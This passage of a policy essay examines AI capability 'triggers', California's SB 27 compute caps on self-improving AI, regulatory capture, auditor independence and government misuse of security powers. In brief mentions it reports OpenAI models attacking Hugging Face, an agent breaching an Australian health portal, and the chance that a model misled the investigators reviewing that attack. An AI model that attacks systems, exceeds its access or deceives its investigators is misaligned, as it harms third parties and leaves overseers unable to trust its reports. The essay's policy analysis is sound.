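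On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the bill would require the largest developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety and capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.

A California bill would let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services limit the computing power that goes into more capable systems, require that a minimum share of computing power go to reducing risks, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. The office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power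 for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter and that the bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving laboratories.

Mowshowitz reads the bill as possibly allowing limits on the growth of capabilities themselves. He supports it but says he would not have a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also welcomed the bill, though one commentator he cites was uneasy about caps set as a share of compute. Lawmakers proposed a simpler alternative on the same day, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

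SB 27 is more flexible than a moratorium, but it is only partly a trigger, because it gives the office plenty of information and a list of possible responses but lets it decide when the evidence justifies them. Bank regulators have similar discretion over the countercyclical buffer, which American regulators have never raised above zero. The office could likewise leave the limits loose for years out of caution, or tighten them well beyond what the evidence supports out of alarm.

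The legislature could make the cap work more like a trigger by adding a default. For example, the cap could tighten by a set amount whenever a capability index rose faster than a stated rate, and loosen when progress slowed, unless the office gave public reasons for doing otherwise. Lifland and colleagues suggested a similar link in August, with the Epoch index as a possible measure. The index would sometimes be misleading, but a mistake would do less damage than under a pure trigger because a limit would already be in force. If a reading came late, that limit would be too loose for a few months rather than absent.

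However, a standing limit does some harm even if AI never becomes dangerous. In the earlier worked example, suppose a mild speed limit does 10 units of harm in every case and makes a trigger more likely to work in time. With a loss of 1,000 units, the limit is worthwhile if it raises that chance by at least 11 percentage points. With a loss of 10,000, one percentage point is enough.

An adjustable speed limit is therefore a compromise between hedging and resilience, but it is closer to hedging than an ordinary trigger is. People who accepted triggers because they impose almost no burden until a danger appears would have to accept some restriction from the start. A waiting period of a few weeks would burden them least, and a lawmaker who wanted support from both camps could reasonably start there and lengthen it if the evidence supported doing so.

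## Can companies or governments bend the triggers?

Somebody has to choose a trigger's indicator, run the test and decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Officials can misuse that discretion, and companies have strong reasons to try to influence it. The evidence so far suggests that AI companies have done more to weaken rules than to use them against rivals. Companies also have cause for concern about the US government, which in 2026 used a security power against Anthropic in what a federal judge found was probably unlawful retaliation.

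### Two kinds of capture

The theory of capture usually starts with "The Theory of Economic Regulation", an article the economist George Stigler published in 1971. He argued that an industry can use state power for its own ends, such as obtaining subsidies or keeping new firms out. In his view, industries generally acquire their own regulation, which then works "primarily for" their benefit. A rule worth $100 million to five companies justifies a lobbying campaign, but if it costs 100 million people a dollar each, hardly any of them will organise against it. Carrigan and Coglianese note that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate the two.

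Stigler probably overstated his case. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's five main weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder view, that a rule can improve safety on balance and still reduce competition because large firms can afford it more easily (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). One of his examples is the American banking reform of 2010, which led many smaller banks to leave the business.

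In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss describe a different kind of capture, "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules it has to follow. They think this is now probably much more common than attempts to expand regulation. They also set a demanding standard for proving capture. A rule must repeatedly depart from the public interest, and the industry must have intended this and worked for it. A weak law alone isn't enough, since legislators may have made an honest mistake. They add that a widespread belief that capture is unstoppable undermines trust in government.

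Either kind of capture could distort a trigger. Stigler's kind would set the threshold low enough to burden small competitors. Corrosive capture would set it so high, or make the test so lenient, that the strict duties never applied.

### Writing the rule

Companies can bend a trigger most easily while legislators are still drafting it, because one amendment affects every later decision. The table compares earlier and final versions of four American state laws.

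| | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, audits | Independent audits | No required audits |
| SB 53, company size | Applied above $100 million in annual revenue | Heaviest duties apply above $500 million |
| RAISE Act, fines | Up to $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 813, lawsuits | Immunity for harm caused by certified models | An audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case |
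| AB 1405, auditors' next job | No job with the audited company for 12 months afterwards | No seeking or accepting a job there during the audit |

SB 53 still had a section on independent audits in August 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*, an analysis of that year's amendments, includes the lower revenue threshold. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the law as the end of a years-long lobbying battle. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a narrower version that lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. Anthropic endorsed the bill, so the leading companies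 did not all want the same thing.

In New York, trade groups and investors campaigned against the RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Four of the five changes in the table favoured companies or their auditors. The exception is SB 813. Its first version would have let a developer escape civil claims by getting a private body to certify its model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The pattern is consistent with corrosive capture, but it does not meet Moss and Carpenter's standard because the texts do not show who asked for each change. A higher revenue threshold could come from lobbying or from a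 sincere wish to spare growing firms. Researchers would need private correspondence between companies and the laws' drafters to tell which, and little of it is public.

The drafting of Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models raised a similar concern. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported in April 2025 that model providers had attended special workshops with the experts drafting the code, while most other participants had far less access. Drafters need to talk to the people who build the models, but this arrangement gave companies more chances than anyone else to argue for narrow duties. Meta refused to sign the finished code, which is some evidence that it was not simply what the industry wanted.

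Companies can also work around a threshold after it becomes law. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds, without data, that firms will split up or rename systems to avoid a stricter category. A company can also end up below a threshold just by training efficiently, as Anthropic did with its recent models, though Anthropic itself asked for a lower threshold.

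### Who pays the evaluator?

The next chance to bend a trigger comes during testing. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read more than 70,000 messages among about 1,200 agents. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

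None of this shows that METR was lenient, and it has publicly criticised companies that gave it access. But an evaluator that needs a company's help with its next investigation may lose that help if it is harsh in the current one.

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan kept that system for some plants. For others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

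The experiment changed several things at once, so researchers cannot tell from it which change mattered most. Nobody has run a similar experiment with AI evaluators, and rechecking a chimney is much cheaper than repeating a months-long biology trial. Still, the incentives are similar enough that a legislature should be wary of letting AI companies pick their own auditors.

California's new laws let AI companies choose their own auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. Under SB 813, a state agency must write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these organizations to charge the companies they assess market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the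 result. This condition stops a company from buying a good report directly, but it does less to stop an auditor from favoring a client whose business it wants to keep. An auditor that earns $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for another four years risks losing $8 million if it writes a harsh report.

AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029, protects whistleblowers among their staff and lets the public report misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows how the 12-month rule on jobs was narrowed to cover only the audit itself. A longer ban would protect independence better, but it could make auditors hard to recruit because the field is so small. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, illustrates how small it is. One of the study's writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the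 California office that receives reports of AI incidents, while a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The study discloses these moves, and they do not discredit its findings, but a regulator will often have to consult people who used to work for a developer or soon will.

A government could instead assign the auditors. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have government examiners do most of the work at first and later have the government assign one accredited verifier to each area of risk. This comes closest to the Gujarat design. It requires an agency with enough expertise to judge the verifiers, and in a field this small the agency would have to compete with the companies for experts.

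### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators have nearly the same access as employees, including to unreleased models and internal messages, so a company would find it much harder to give them a selective account of events. They could also notice if staff ran a test half-heartedly.

People who check a company's work from inside it may come to think like the people around them. The US Federal Aviation Administration has long allowed some Boeing employees to approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. In 2020, a congressional committee investigating the 737 MAX found that some of these employees had known about safety concerns and not passed them on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure.

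Evaluators embedded at AI companies would be less open to company influence if someone other than the company paid them and if they moved to a different company every year or two, although they would lose some of their accumulated knowledge with each move. They also need the right to report to a regulator without the company's permission. METR had no comparable freedom to report to the public on its work at Anthropic, because the company decided which evidence to redact.

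### Declaring the crossing and granting exceptions

A company that doesn't want a trigger to fire can dispute what counts as crossing the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives the example of OpenAI not reporting a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. OpenAI also has not said whether it told Europe's AI Office about its agent's breach of the Australian health portal. The institute thinks this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. The duty depends on how one reads a single definition, and a company can take advantage of such a definition without lobbying anyone.

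A panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June 2026, can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. According to The Next Web, an alert activates the Commission's powers to investigate. The developer cannot block the alert, but the Commission still decides how to respond.

The European code asks providers to bring in outside evaluators, but excuses them if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. These exceptions are reasonable, but the provider is the first to judge whether they apply. A regulator could limit the harm from a wrong judgement by making each exception expire after a few months and publishing the reason for it.

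### Money and repeal

Companies that cannot persuade legislators to drop a rule can try to unseat them. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund reports raising $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one national framework instead of differing state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up separate groups for state elections.

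On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums indicate how much the donors care, but not how much influence they bought, because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. The rival fund's attack on Bores could still influence legislators elsewhere who are considering sponsoring a similar bill.

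A federal law could cancel state triggers. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) considers the future of some of them unclear as a result. In June 2026 the press reported that the White House was considering a bargain in which large technology firms would support a package of online safety bills in return for some federal override of state AI rules. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) urged the companies to refuse. A bargain like that could remove a threshold for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is, much as Congress loosened the rules for large banks once the memory of the financial crisis had faded.

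Companies also campaign for rules they like. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the approach shared by California, New York and Illinois as a basis for a national standard. A company's position on a rule does not prove whether the rule is good or weak, so it is more useful to ask what the rule would cost and who would bear that cost.

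### Who bears the cost of frontier-only rules?

Critics say that rules covering only frontier developers protect large laboratories from competition. They also make the opposite charge, that the laboratories write these rules too weak to matter.

SB 53's costs do not support the first charge well, because most of the burden falls on the companies that supposedly benefit. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue pays 1% of it and one with $50 billion pays 0.01%. A start-up with $20 million would pay 25%, but the law exempts it from the heaviest duties.

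Stricter rules would be more open to the charge that they favour established companies. Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that compulsory government vetting of new models would harm competition. Peltzman's examples suggest that this is because an established company can more easily withstand a wait for approval. A cap on the share of computing power used for research could also favour the leaders. Suppose a leading laboratory uses half its computing power for research and the rest for customers, while a challenger with few customers uses 90% for research. A 15% cap would cut the leader's research computing by 70% and the challenger's by 83%, and the leader could earn money from the chips it freed.

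The second charge has better evidence. If a trigger comes too late, the public suffers most of the harm, while the developer has saved the cost of the audit or the delay. SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, still called the law's framework premature. It also opposed AB 1405. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules.

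Whether SB 53 is too weak depends on its purpose. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies, with companies designing their own risk management and public bodies checking their claims. They call it a critical first step, but think California needs more capacity for evaluation and better information about serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) is harsher, warning that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

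Each of these views can be right for a disclosure law, but a trigger needs more, because its strict duties depend on a test result. If the company supplies that result and nobody checks it, the company controls the trigger. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, so the industry does not always get its way. Annual audits are still infrequent for an indicator that doubles every three months, since it would grow 16-fold between audits.

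### When the government bends the rule

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government had previously reserved this label for companies it linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same evening.

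The department had a serious argument that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a tool they depend on. It could have acted on that argument just by ending the contract. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the company was likely to prove the government had punished it for its public position. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case.

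The dispute involved no AI trigger, since nobody claimed that a model had crossed a danger threshold, but it shows that officials may use a security power as leverage in a disagreement about something else. Officials may also lift a security restriction in exchange for money. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license exports of certain chips to China in return for 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from the sales, a payment that did not reduce any security risk the chips posed.

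A power to stop AI models would offer even more leverage. A 14-day order that shut down every product of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would cost it about $1.9 billion in sales. An official might never need to issue the order, because a private threat could be enough to change the company's position on an unrelated matter. Favouritism would be even harder to detect, because the official could judge a rival's test results ambiguous and do nothing.

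### Automatic or discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger, with both the threshold and the response fixed in law, gives some protection against lobbying and bargaining because it leaves officials no decision to influence. But a fixed rule is easier to game, because the company knows exactly which number to stay under. An official with discretion can recognise an obvious trick, but can also be persuaded to ignore a real danger.

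A law can combine an automatic trigger with an official's judgment. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of gaming the trigger and, independently, a 30% chance of persuading the official not to act. If either one is enough to impose the duties, the company must defeat both to escape, and it has a 9% chance of doing so. If the law requires both, the company has a 51% chance of escaping. The 9% figure is optimistic, since one misleading test result could both keep the trigger from firing and persuade the official not to act.

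Letting either one act would allow a malicious official to impose duties on a company that had crossed no threshold. This risk is tolerable if the duty is an extra round of testing, but the official should still have to convince a judge before imposing a long shutdown.

Nobody knows how likely companies or governments are to bend a trigger. No government has yet enforced a statutory capability threshold against a developer that disputed the result, so evidence about a trigger's later stages must come from voluntary policies, incident reports and other industries.

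### Courts, publication and liability

Judicial review protects companies better than it protects the public. Anthropic won its first injunction about a month after the dispute became public, which is fast for a court but a long time for a company to be losing customers. People who fear a model have little recourse if a regulator does nothing. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1985, American courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's choice not to enforce a law. A legislature could partly correct this imbalance by letting an expert panel like Europe's demand that the regulator publish an answer within a set time.

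Published test results help against both kinds of misuse. Outsiders can see whether a regulator treated two similar models differently, or whether a company's conclusion does not follow from its data. Some results have to stay secret because they would help an attacker, so a second evaluator should see the full results.

Liability works without anyone declaring that a threshold has been crossed, and a company cannot easily lobby a jury. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills on frontier AI have moved away from liability and towards transparency since the fight over SB 1047. Legislators can also weaken liability through the audit system. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill's drafters dropped immunity and then tried a milder protection, under which courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person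 proved otherwise. A developer could have paid a certifier of its choice and received that protection in return. Under the final text, a court can consider the audit but can also ask how good it was and who paid for it.
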